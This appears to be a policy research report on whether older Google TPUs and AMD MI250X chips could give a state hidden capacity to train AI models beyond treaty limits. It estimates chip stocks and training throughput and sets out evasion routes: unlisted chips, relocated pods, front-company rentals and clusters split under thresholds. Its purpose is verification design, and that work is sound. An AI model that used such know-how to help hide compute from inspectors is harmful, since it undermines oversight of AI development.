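# Older non-Nvidia AI accelerators as covert training capacity

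## What covert training capacity is and how old chips are measured

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip built or sold mainly for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. Nvidia, the American maker of graphics processors (GPUs), dominates the market, but several other firms have designed accelerators. Google has its tensor processing units (TPUs), AMD has the Instinct line, which includes the MI100 and MI250X, and Intel has the Gaudi, which it acquired when it bought the Israeli start-up Habana Labs in 2019. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, has the Ascend 910. The early generations of these chips are now four to nine years old. Some have left service, and the rest can still train a language model, though more slowly than new chips.

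Several researchers have proposed that states agree to limit how much computation goes into training an AI model, and that they check on one another. No such agreement exists yet, but it is the main setting in which the age of these chips matters. Covert training capacity here means working chips that can train large models and that the other parties do not know of or do not monitor. Older non-Nvidia accelerators are one possible source. How much capacity they could provide depends on the installed base, meaning the chips of a type that still exist and can run, which is smaller than the number ever made.

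### Why the location of chips matters

A harmful training run and a harmless one use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so verification proposals tend to start with the chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a scheme in which inspectors check a random sample of a party's chips for logged traces of a forbidden run. A large run occupies many chips, so random sampling catches it with high probability, provided the list of chips is complete. A state with enough unlisted chips could train on those and pass every inspection. The scheme therefore depends on the baseline declaration, the first inventory that each party hands over.

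Old chips are the most likely to go uncounted. A treaty's definition may leave them out. If it covered only chips with at least half the speed of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, every older chip with a known speed in the table below would be excluded. Records may also be incomplete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would trace chips partly through sales records covering "the previous few years", which could easily exclude a chip sold in 2019. An owner may also have written chips off and recorded them as scrap while they sit in a warehouse or with a reseller. The MIRI draft addresses this by counting broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until someone certifies their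 destruction.

Researchers outside MIRI share this worry. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten ways of detecting violations and how they might be evaded. They listed local manufacture and "use of older chips" as ways to evade customs-data analysis, which tracks hardware across borders through import and export records. Shavit conceded that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been shipped to buyers by 2023, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to locate them. He thought such chips might matter less each year as newer ones got faster. Until then, they limit how small a training run his system can reliably detect.

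### Training, running a model, and the arithmetic of both

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, by running text through the model and adjusting the parameters after each batch. Inference, which means running the finished model, does not change the parameters. Training and inference have very different hardware requirements.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes, which fits on eleven of Google's TPU v3 chips with 32 gigabytes each. Training also has to store a gradient (the direction in which to adjust) and running averages for every parameter. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter in total, which for GPT-3 comes to 2.8 terabytes, or 88 chips, not counting memory for the data passing through the model. Training at a practical speed takes many more chips.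 All of them must exchange results at every step, and each step waits for the slowest exchange, so the links between chips have to be fast. For inference, separate small groups of chips can answer different users without exchanging data with each other. Scher and colleagues suggest using this difference as a control, because with the algorithms of 2025, chips on slow network cables can serve a model but cannot effectively train one.

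To turn loose accelerators into training capacity, a state would need the matching servers, switches and cables. It would also need working versions of the software the chip requires: the compiler, math libraries, communication library and training framework.

Two formulas cover most of what follows. The unit in both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers; FLOP/s is the number of such operations a second, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion a second. What a set of chips can supply is

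training FLOP = chips × peak throughput × utilization × seconds

Peak throughput is the most FLOP/s that a chip can do on paper, and utilization is the share of that peak that a real run achieves. What a model needs is roughly

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. The six comes from two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter and token on the way forward through the model, and about four on the way back, when the chips work out the gradients. The rule holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For a sparse model, which uses only some of them each time, one counts only those it uses.

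GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it needed 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ that Shavit lists. Suppose a state had 1,000 TPU v3 chips, each with a peak of 123 TFLOP/s, and ran them at 40% utilization. They would do 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and finish in 6.4 million seconds, or 74 days. With 250 chips, the run would take about 300 days. With 1,000 chips and bad software that managed only 20% utilization, it would take 148 days. A state can therefore make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, within limits. Halving utilization slows training as much as halving the number of chips, so the quality of each maker's software matters a lot in judging these chips.

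### The chips on paper

The table lists the makers' published specifications for the older chips, with Nvidia's A100 and H100 for comparison. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) was the foundry, the company that manufactured the silicon, for every chip in the table. The figure in nanometers is TSMC's label for the process generation. Peak figures are for dense arithmetic and exclude the doubling that some makers advertise for matrices with many zeros.

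Developers train most large models mainly in one of two 16-bit formats, fp16 or bf16. The older fp16 is more precise but has a narrow range, so small gradients can round to zero unless programmers rescale them. The newer bf16 is less precise but has a much wider range, which usually makes training easier. FP8 and INT8 are 8-bit formats for floating-point numbers and integers, respectively.

| Chip | Year | Foundry | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory | Number formats (16-bit and below) | H100e |
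|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v2 | 2017 | TSMC, 16 nm | 46 | 16 GB | bf16 | 0.05 |
| Google TPU v3 | 2018 | TSMC, 16 nm | 123 | 32 GB | bf16 | 0.12 |
| Google TPU v4 | 2021 (cloud preview 2022) | TSMC, 7 nm | 275 | 32 GB | bf16; INT8 at the same speed | 0.28 |
| AMD MI100 | 2020 | TSMC, 7 nm | 185 | 32 GB | fp16; bf16 at half speed; INT8 at the same speed | 0.19 |
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | TSMC, 6 nm | 383 | 128 GB | fp16, bf16; INT8 at the same speed | 0.39 |
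| Intel Gaudi 1 | 2019 | TSMC, 16 nm | no agreed figure | 32 GB | bf16 | – |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 2022 | TSMC, 7 nm | 432 | 96 GB | fp16, bf16; FP8 at double speed | 0.44 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | TSMC, 7 nm | 256 | 32 GB | fp16; INT8 at double speed | 0.26 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | TSMC, 7 nm | 312 | 40 or 80 GB | fp16, bf16; INT8 at double speed | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | TSMC, 5 nm class | 989.5 | 80 GB | fp16, bf16; FP8 and INT8 at double speed | 1 |

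The last column gives each chip's H100-equivalent (H100e), which is its 16-bit peak divided by the H100's 989.5 TFLOP/s. The first Gaudi's cell is empty because Habana marketed the chip on measured training speed rather than on a peak. The MI100's 0.19 is too high for training in bf16, where its peak drops by half. On this measure, the TPU v4, MI250X, Gaudi 2 and Ascend 910 are in the same class as the A100, which was used to train many well-known models. The TPU v2 is below that class, and it takes more than twenty of them to match one H100 even in theoretical peak.

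A second convention compares chips by their 8-bit peaks instead, and mixing the two leads to errors of a factor of two. *AI Chip Sales*, a public dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses this convention on the ground that 8-bit formats are now common for inference and for training at the major laboratories. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the H100e value of a chip with no faster 8-bit mode roughly halves. The TPU v4 falls from 0.28 to 0.14 and the MI250X from 0.39 to 0.19. The A100, the Ascend 910 and the Gaudi 2 also run twice as fast at 8 bits, so their values stay the same.

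Epoch AI notes that the choice does not matter in most cases, because peak speed usually rises as the numbers get shorter, but it often does matter for old chips. Five of the seven older non-Nvidia chips with a known peak (the three TPUs and the two from AMD) have no faster 8-bit mode. The Ascend 910's INT8 speed also matters little here, since integer arithmetic at that precision is used mostly for inference. 16 bits is therefore the better measure of what a hidden stock could train, though a rival using H100s in FP8 may get up to twice the 16-bit speed from each chip.

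Either way, H100e is a theoretical figure. It leaves out memory speed, link speed and the state of the software, and on some of these chips theoretical and actual performance differ widely.

### What the public count leaves out

Epoch AI's dataset, probably the first source people consult on how many AI chips exist, estimates sales or shipments by maker, model and quarter. For AMD and Nvidia, Epoch AI divides reported revenue by estimated prices. Google does not publish TPU volumes, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, the American chip company that arranges TPU production, and divides by a modeled price per chip. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. In most of the resulting ranges, the high end is about twice the low end.

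The series begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for everyone else, so it excludes nearly everything of interest in the table. The TPU v2, TPU v3, MI100 and first Ascend 910 do not appear, and the Huawei figures cover two successors, the 910B and 910C. The TPU v4 appears only for its last months, because Epoch AI dates the end of its production to 2023, and the MI250X only as a small remnant of AMD's sales in early 2024. The dataset does not track Gaudi. It also does not subtract chips that owners have retired, so its totals show cumulative sales rather than the number of chips still in use.

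This is sensible for Epoch AI's own purpose. Sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the world's computing power even if no chip ever failed. Epoch AI estimates the cumulative total for the makers it covers at about 20 million H100e, on its 8-bit scale, and a few hundred thousand old chips would barely change that total.

For verification, though, Scher and colleagues answer the argument from growth by saying that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They calculate that 1,000 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in 11.7 days, assuming FP8 and 50% utilization. Old chips worth 1,000 H100e at 16 bits would need about 23 days at the same utilization. Those chips would be about a twenty-thousandth of Epoch AI's total, although the two figures use different scales. Installing new chips elsewhere would shrink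 that share without changing the time needed.

### What an agreement might cap

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is the main limit in the MIRI draft, which dates from November 2025 and is the most detailed text of its kind. It is useful as a yardstick, though its drafters call their numbers guesses and no government has adopted them. The limits on training are:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training a new model is forbidden. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴.
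- Above 10²³ FLOP, so is further training of an existing model. This covers any model that predates the agreement, including those whose parameters anyone can download.
- From 10²² FLOP up to these limits, a party must report the run in advance and win the inspectors' approval.

The limit on further training may matter most for a state with old chips. The 1,000 TPU v3 chips in the earlier example would need about 235 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about 24 days to do 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that someone else had already trained on far better hardware.

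Under a separate hardware limit, any set of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s must be kept in a declared, monitored facility if the chips share a site, work together on a task, or have links between servers that total more than 25 gigabits a second. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the number so that a cluster just inside the limit could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, again in FP8 at 50% utilization.

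A cluster can cross this threshold on computing speed, at 15,824 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or on memory, at 1,280 gigabytes. Every older chip in the table with a known peak has more memory for its speed than an H100, so it hits the memory limit first. Ten MI250X hold 1,280 gigabytes but amount to only 3.9 H100e, and forty TPU v3 hold the same but amount to only 5. If a state kept its MI250X in separate groups of ten to stay within the rules, each group would take about sixteen and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 50% utilization. Small lawful clusters of old chips therefore pose little danger under this draft, unless the state found a way to make many of them work together, which the draft also forbids. To gain anything, the state would have to run hundreds or thousands of chips as one cluster and hide it.

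## Google's TPU v2, v3 and v4: a large fleet held by one company

Google designed its TPUs to run in clusters of this size, which it calls pods. Each chip in a pod connects to its neighbors through links separate from the ordinary data-center network, so that hundreds or thousands of chips can train one model. On paper, one v3 chip equals 0.12 of an H100, and a full v3 pod equals 127 H100s.

Google's TPU v1, from 2015, and v4i, from 2020, do not matter here because they only run finished models. Jouppi and Swing (2023), two Google engineers, presented the v4 as an enlarged v4i for training, with two computing cores of the kind used in the v4i, twice its memory and a denser set of links.

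### Three generations of pods

| | TPU v2 | TPU v3 | TPU v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in a pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Peak of a pod, bf16 (TFLOP/s) | about 12,000 | 126,000 | about 1,130,000 |
| H100e of a pod | 12 | 127 | 1,138 |
| Links | fixed 16 × 16 grid | fixed 32 × 32 grid | 64 cubes of 64 chips, joined by optical switches |
| Cooling | air | liquid | liquid |

The v2 and v3 grids are tori, meaning that the links at each edge wrap around to the opposite edge, so every chip has four neighbors. The v4 grid has three dimensions, so every chip has six. The third dimension keeps the paths between chips short. Data needs at most 32 hops to cross a v3 pod and at most 24 to cross a v4 pod wired as a 16 × 16 × 16 torus, even though the v4 pod has four times as many chips.

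A model of one billion parameters, small enough to fit on a single v3 chip, illustrates how training uses the links. Each of the 1,024 chips in a pod holds a full copy and processes its own share of the text. At the end of every step, the chips add up their gradients, an operation called an all-reduce, so that all the copies change in the same way. In the usual method, each chip passes partial sums to its neighbor and sends about twice the size of the gradients in total, here 4 gigabytes.

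If the chips process a million tokens per step at 40% utilization, the arithmetic takes 0.12 seconds. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* gives an all-reduce bandwidth of 340 terabytes a second for the pod, or about 330 gigabytes a second per chip, so the exchange takes about 0.012 seconds. Over a 25-gigabit connection between servers, the threshold in the MIRI draft, the same exchange would take about 1.3 seconds. The chips would then spend more than 90% of their time waiting, although programmers can shorten the wait by starting the exchange before the arithmetic finishes. Fast links matter even more for models too large to fit on one chip, because engineers split them across chips that must swap intermediate results many times within each step.

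### How many exist

No public count exists for the v2, v3 or v4. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2026) charts the mix of hardware in Google's production fleet but hides the axis values for confidentiality.

The only firm production figure from Google is for the TPU v1. Andy Swing, a Google hardware engineer, says in *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024) that his team expected to build fewer than 10,000 and ended up building more than 100,000. Those chips cannot train a model, so they add nothing to covert training capacity, but they show that Google was making its own chips in six-figure quantities from the start.

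In May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company already had many v4 pods and would "soon have dozens", Data Center Dynamics reported. If he meant two to five dozen, the total would be about 98,000 to 246,000 chips, or 27,000 to 68,000 H100e. However, Pichai was describing a plan, and Google kept buying the chip until 2023. A year after that statement, he announced eight v4 pods for cloud customers at a data center in Mayes County, Oklahoma, which The Next Platform (2022), a trade publication, described in detail. Those eight are the largest group of pods whose number and location are known.

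Documented pods give a minimum for each generation:

| Chip | Evidence | Chips made, at least | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | full pods for rent in Iowa and the Netherlands | 512 | 24 |
| v3 | four pods joined into one machine | 4,096 | 509 |
| v4 | eight pods in Oklahoma | 32,768 | 9,107 |

The true numbers are probably several times higher, at least for the v4. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model, announced in December 2023, on v4 pods in several data centers at once, so the pods cannot all have been in Oklahoma.

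Epoch AI's sales figures leave out most v4 production, which was already large-scale in 2020 according to Jouppi and Swing, but its cost model estimates that Google paid $2,700 to $4,500 per v4, with a median of $3,400. At the median, the chips for all eight Oklahoma pods cost about $110 million, and the chips for two dozen pods would cost about $330 million, excluding networking and servers. Google planned to spend $9.5 billion on American data centers and offices in 2022, so the cost of the chips would not have stopped it from building many more pods than it announced.

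### What Google trained on them

Google and its London laboratory, DeepMind, published details of several large training runs on these pods. Some of the FLOP and utilization figures below are calculated with the formulas in the previous section.

| Model | Chips | Duration | Training FLOP | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard, a sparse translation model (2020) | 1,024 v3 | 3–4 days | 1.3 × 10²² | 31–39% |
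| Meena, a chatbot (2020) | 1,024 v3 | 30 days | 1.1 × 10²³ | 34% |
| Gopher, 280 billion parameters (2021) | 4,096 v3 | 38 days | 5.0 × 10²³ | about 30% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters (2022) | 6,144 v4 | 50 days, plus 14 days on half the chips | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 46% while running, about 30% overall |

PaLM's 46% utilization covers only the time when training was running normally. Over the full 64 days, including stops and repeated steps, the chips delivered about 30% of their theoretical peak. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and Patterson, 2023) reports that a large language model trained at an average of about 60% of peak. Such figures usually include repeated arithmetic, because the chips save memory by discarding intermediate results on the way forward through the model and recomputing them on the way back. PaLM's 46% excludes this repeated work, so it is the figure to use with the formula of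 six FLOP per parameter and token.

The runs show that Google's software was mature. It handled sparse and dense models on two generations of chips, and for PaLM it split one training run across two pods. At PaLM's running utilization, a single v4 pod would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 22 days. Outsiders could use the software too, including Cohere, LG AI Research, Meta AI and Salesforce Research, which Google gave early access to the v4. But their work took place in Google's data centers, where Google's staff kept the pods running.

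### What would work if a pod moved

A state that took a pod out of Google's data center and tried to run it elsewhere would first need a compiler. Many processors have caches, which automatically keep recently used data close at hand. The TPU has memories that software must manage directly, as AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* (2020) noted, so Google's compiler, XLA, has to plan in advance how data moves. Much of XLA is open source, but the part that controls a TPU comes in libtpu, a library that Google distributes without its source code.

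Copies of libtpu almost certainly exist outside Google. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes*, customers have had full control of the servers attached to their rented TPUs since June 2021, and libtpu sits on those servers. An old copy should keep working with an old chip and training frameworks from the same period, and Google was still adding experimental PyTorch features for the v2 and v3 in March 2023. However, the chips' new owner could not fix bugs in the library and might struggle to run newer kinds of model efficiently.

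The generations differ most in their networks. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who publishes notes on large computing systems, describes the links in v2 and v3 pods as static. A state that moved one of these pods would have to reconnect every cable in its original place, but it would need no software to rearrange the network. The older cables are also easier to route. Swing told Gartenberg that his team hardly had to worry about how sharply the cables bent in v2 and v3 pods, whereas in the latest generation a badly routed cable does not work at all.

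In a v4 pod, the links between the cubes run through optical circuit switches, which connect one fiber to another without converting the light into an electrical signal. Lockwood explains that Borg, Google's job scheduler, sends commands to a program called the Pod Manager, which resets the switches for each job in about ten seconds. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider system that runs these pods, including automatic recovery from hardware faults. Borg and the Pod Manager are internal to Google, and cloud customers never receive copies.

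A state without them might still set the switches permanently or replace them with direct fibers. The pod would then have a fixed shape, like a v3 pod, and could not route around a failed cube. If neither worked, each cube of 64 chips could run alone, though the pod would lose most of its value. One cube equals 17.8 H100e, just over the MIRI draft's threshold of 16, and at 40% utilization it would take about 164 days to do 10²³ FLOP.

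Anyone taking a pod would also have to take the surrounding equipment. The Next Platform estimates that a v2 pod needs 128 server processors and a v3 pod needs 256. The chips in a v3 pod draw about 225 kilowatts on average and need liquid cooling, and the chips in a v4 pod draw about 800 kilowatts. The only source of replacement chips would be other TPUs of the same generation. Google keeps some v4 cubes in reserve during large runs so that failures cause little delay, but a state with a single stolen pod would have to set aside part of it for spares from the start.

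All these problems are smaller if the pod stays where it is and Google's engineers cooperate, because the software is current, spare parts are on site, and the pod's cables don't have to be unplugged.

### Old chips that are still at work

The best evidence that Google still runs its oldest training chips is a remark by Amin Vahdat, who leads its AI infrastructure: "Our 7- and 8-year-old TPUs have 100 percent utilization." He added that customers would prefer the newest chips but would take whatever they could get. Vahdat was speaking at Runtime, an event held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which posted Patel, Vahdat and Raghuram's *Building the Real-World Infrastructure for AI* (2025) that October. Both remarks appear in a16z's transcript, *Surviving the AI Sprint*.

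Chips of that age are v2s and v3s. Vahdat evidently used "utilization" to mean that the chips are always busy, since no chip reaches 100% of its peak throughput in practice. He did not say how many chips there were or provide data, and he was speaking at an industry event about how strong demand was. Still, he is in a position to know, and the claim is plausible in a year when AI companies could not get enough hardware.

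If he is right, Google probably has few working TPUs sitting idle in a warehouse, because it could put them to use. The remark doesn't cover how many chips Google has already removed, though, and Vahdat gave a reason for removing some when he named power as one of the main limits on growth. By Google's figures, a v3 delivers about 0.56 TFLOP/s per watt and a v4 about 1.4, so a data center that has run out of power can get two and a half times the computation from the same power by replacing v3s with v4s. Chips that Google removed for this reason would still work. If a stock of idle v2 and v3 chips exists, it most likely came from such replacements, but there is no public record of its size or of what Google does with chips it takes out of service.

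Someone who controls what the chips run can also use those that are already busy. In an interview published by Latitude Media (2026), Vahdat said that training moves to newer clusters after a year or two and that the old capacity then probably serves finished models. Serving does not damage the links between a pod's chips, so a v4 pod now used for serving could go back to training as long as Google leaves those links in place. Unlike using forgotten chips from a warehouse, this would take capacity from the owner's other work, and the people who lost that capacity would notice.

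Google's customers could still rent all three generations in early 2026. A March 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones* lists the v2 in Iowa, the Netherlands and Taiwan, the v3 in Iowa and the Netherlands, and the v4 in one American zone. The release notes up to June 2026 contain no notice withdrawing any of them. However, Google shows signs of slowly phasing them out. Its newer way of renting out TPUs, through its general Compute Engine service, supports only the v5p, v6e and TPU7x, and Google Cloud warns that its largest configurations are in short supply.

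### Who could get at them

Google rented out these generations but did not sell them. Data Center Dynamics reported that policy in 2021, when the v4 was new, and Epoch AI still attributes every TPU to Google in its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. The policy has since changed for newer generations. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that Google now sells TPUs as well as renting them, so other companies and perhaps other states will own some. One American company has the v2, v3 and v4 chips, the software and spare parts for them, and the staff who know how to run them.

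The United States is therefore the only state with an obvious way to get this capacity. Its government could ask Google to set pods aside or try to compel it by law, and Google could run the training in buildings where TPUs already draw power every day. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in newer TPUs, so a few old pods would be a small part of what inspectors had to count. The plan's weak point is the number of people who would have to keep it secret, including Google's managers and the engineers who schedule and repair the pods.

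Some of the chips are in other countries. Google Cloud lists v3 slices larger than four chips, including a full pod of 1,024 chips, only in Eemshaven in the Netherlands. The Dutch state could seize them, but Google would know as soon as the machines were disconnected from its network, and the seizure would be hard to keep secret from the other parties to an agreement.

A state with no TPUs on its territory, such as China, could try to rent them through a front company. Google Cloud has required its staff to approve each request for v4 capacity. A renter who got through would be using chips that Google still owned and monitored in its own data centers. If the United States had declared those data centers, the renter would be breaking the rules on monitored hardware and would still have no hidden chips of its own.

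## AMD's MI100 and MI250X: chips concentrated in public supercomputers

AMD, like Google, has never published how many of its older AI chips it made. But most of its MI250X chips are easy to find, because governments bought them for scientific supercomputers and announced the details. Researchers use these machines for work such as climate and fusion simulations, and some train language models on them.

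An MI250X contains two compute dies, called GCDs, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. Software treats each GCD as a separate GPU, so papers often report twice as many GPUs as there are physical units. Here, "card" means a whole MI250X.

### Where the cards are

| Machine | Location | MI250X cards | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, United States | 37,632 | 14,566 |
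| LUMI | Kajaani, Finland | 11,912 | 4,611 |
| Adastra | Montpellier, France | about 1,350 | 520 |
| Setonix | Perth, Australia | about 770 | 300 |
| Dardel | Stockholm, Sweden | about 220 | 90 |

Frontier opened with 9,408 nodes, or servers, each holding four cards. LUMI has 2,978 nodes of almost the same design, according to LUMI's *GPU nodes*. Together, the two machines hold about 95% of the roughly 52,000 cards in the table.

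No public figure exists for the total number of MI250X cards, but their price helps limit how many could be in unknown hands. At Epoch AI's price range of $8,000 to $12,000 per card, unknown buyers would have paid about $415 million to $620 million for as many cards as these five sites bought. Companies that spent that much on AI chips in 2022 and 2023 nearly always bought from Nvidia, and an AMD order of that size would probably have attracted attention.

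A reasonable guess is that the five sites hold 60% to 90% of all MI250X cards, which leaves 6,000 to 35,000 elsewhere. This guess is based on little more than price and the lack of evidence for other large buyers. At the high end, the 35,000 cards would amount to about 13,000 H100e, nearly as much capacity as Frontier.

Some of the missing cards went into test machines at American laboratories. Others may be in commercial data centers. Microsoft said in 2022 that its Azure cloud would offer MI200-series chips, which include the MI250X, for large-scale AI training, but it did not say how many it had bought. A full inventory would also have to cover the MI250 and MI210, two closely related chips that AMD sold to a wider range of customers.

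Much less is known about the MI100. The clearest example of an MI100 system is Spock, a small machine that Oak Ridge set up in 2021 so programmers could prepare for Frontier. It had 36 nodes with four MI100s each, or 144 cards, equal to 27 H100e in fp16 and half that in bf16. The MI100 is an ordinary plug-in card, so universities and companies could buy a few at a time without announcing it. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in August 2022, AMD said the new rules would stop MI250 shipments but that it did not expect them to affect the MI100. Some MI100s may therefore have reached China legally, though there is no public count.

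### A training run on a twentieth of Frontier

The best-documented training run on these chips took place mostly in early December 2024. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe training a language model on 795 billion tokens using 512 of Frontier's nodes, or 4,096 GCDs. They believed it might be the largest completed language-model run on AMD hardware at the time, by number of chips working in parallel.

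The model has a "recurrent-depth" design, which passes each piece of text through the same middle layers repeatedly, 32 times on average during training, so that it can do more computation on a problem without more parameters. It has only 3.5 billion parameters but uses nearly as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 32 billion. The usual formula of six FLOP per parameter and token therefore gives a figure about ten times too low. The measured speed implies that the run took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

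The speed of each GCD fell at every step from the specification sheet to the full run:

| Measurement | TFLOP/s per GCD | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's specification | 192 | 100% |
| Best single matrix multiplication | 125 | 65% |
| Training on one node (8 GCDs) | 109 | 57% |
| Training on 512 nodes (4,096 GCDs) | 52–64 | 27–33% |

The first drop comes from the chip and its math libraries, since a single matrix multiplication runs on one chip. The last drop is proportionally larger and comes from making the nodes work together.

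Frontier's nodes exchange data over Slingshot, a network made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which also built the machine. AMD's communication library needs an add-on and particular settings to use Slingshot at full speed. With those settings, Geiping and colleagues found that training became unstable between 128 and 256 nodes. The exchange of gradients would hang, leaving every chip waiting for data that never arrived. Slower settings would have avoided the hangs but made the run impractical. After much trial and error, the team stopped the hangs by writing its own exchange routine, which sent the gradients in fixed-size packets.

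The workaround was still slow. The chips took roughly 15 seconds to process the 16.8 million or so tokens between exchanges, compared with about 8 seconds if each node had run as fast as it did alone. The gradients of a 3.5-billion-parameter model fill only 7 gigabytes at 16 bits, and Slingshot should in theory exchange them among all the nodes in a second or two. Software therefore probably caused most of the delay, and better software might recover some of the lost time.

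The small number of parameters also helped. A conventional model that needed the same amount of computation would have had about nine times as many gradients to exchange, and engineers would have had to split it across several GCDs. The run is good evidence that a few thousand MI250X cards can train a model, but it does not prove that they would train a large conventional model equally well.

Even so, 2,048 cards, about 5% of Frontier's total, were enough for a run well above 10²³ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit on further training of an existing model. At the same average speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for new models, in about 49 days.

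### Larger and more conventional models

Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, tested how well conventional models train on much larger parts of Frontier. They built AxoNN, an open-source framework that splits each matrix multiplication across many GPUs and starts exchanging data while the chips are still calculating. They increased the model's size along with the number of chips and repeated the test on two Nvidia machines, Perlmutter in California and Alps in Switzerland.

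| Machine | Chips | Parameters | Speed (petaFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 512 GCDs | 5 billion | 40 | 41% |
| Frontier | 4,096 GCDs | 40 billion | 296 | 38% |
| Frontier | 8,192 GCDs | 80 billion | 571 | 36% |
| Frontier | 16,384 GCDs | 160 billion | 1,020 | 32% |
| Frontier | 32,768 GCDs | 320 billion | 1,381 | 22% |
| Perlmutter | 4,096 A100s | 40 billion | 620 | 49% |
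| Alps | 6,144 H100s | 60 billion | 1,423 | 23% |

As a share of peak performance, the MI250X did worse than the A100 in this test but better than the much newer H100. Low utilization on Frontier therefore depends partly on how well the framework suits the machine and is not purely an AMD problem.

These benchmarks ran for only ten training steps, so they don't measure how often crashes would interrupt weeks of training. The figures also look somewhat high for use with the formula of six FLOP per parameter and token. Singh and colleagues estimated that training an 80-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would take 25.5 days with 8,192 GCDs. The formula gives a total of 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP for that model, so each GCD would do 53 TFLOP/s of useful work, or 28% of peak, rather than 36%. The difference arises mainly because their count includes arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory.

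That 28% falls within the 27–33% that Geiping and colleagues achieved, even though the models and software are very different. About 30% is therefore a fair assumption for a competent team using a few thousand MI250X cards. Larger runs lose more to communication, but at the speed of the 32,768-GCD test, less than half of Frontier could still do more than 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, not counting the repeated arithmetic.

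The links between Frontier's nodes are the main weakness. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (Xu, Shafi and colleagues, 2025) compares a Frontier node with a standard Nvidia server containing eight A100s. The Nvidia server can send 200 gigabytes a second to other servers, twice as much as a Frontier node. Inside the server, any two A100s can exchange up to 600 gigabytes a second, compared with 200 for two GCDs on the same AMD card and 50 to 100 for GCDs on different cards.

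Xu and colleagues arranged the training data to fit these differences. A common method called ZeRO-3 spreads the parameters, gradients and running averages over every chip, which saves memory but requires constant traffic between nodes. Their version works at three levels:

- The two GCDs on a card share one copy of the parameters, so the most frequent exchanges use the fastest link.
- The eight GCDs in a node divide the gradients among themselves.
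- All the GCDs in the run divide the running averages, which they need only once per step.

The method also rounds many numbers to 8 or 4 bits before sending them. On 48 nodes (384 GCDs), it trained a 20-billion-parameter model 2.4 times as fast as plain ZeRO-3 and 1.7 times as fast as ZeRO++, an improved version that already used some of the same ideas. Training error fell at about the same rate as with ZeRO-3 in a short test of up to 14 billion tokens. The method works best for models of up to about 36 billion parameters, because two GCDs have to hold all the parameters.

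Methods like this would matter if a state moved some of these cards to a site with a poorer network. Slow links would still cause delays, but programmers who know exactly how the hardware is connected can reduce them considerably.

Researchers in Finland have trained complete models on LUMI. *FinGPT* (Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues, 2023) describes seven Finnish language models trained on up to 192 nodes, or 1,536 GCDs. The largest had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. The paper reports stable training for all seven.

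The same team continued training BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion parameters that had been trained on 46 languages but not Finnish, using a mix of its original data and Finnish text. The MIRI draft caps this kind of further training at 10²³ FLOP, which allows about 95 billion more tokens for a model of BLOOM's size.

Later users of LUMI trained on more data. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, trained its OLMo 7B model twice, once on up to 256 LUMI nodes and once on Nvidia A100s. The results were nearly identical after 2 trillion tokens. In 2025, AMD's Finnish subsidiary Silo AI and its partners released Poro 2, made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 models on another 165 billion tokens. This additional training took about 7 × 10²² FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version.

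### How AMD's software matured

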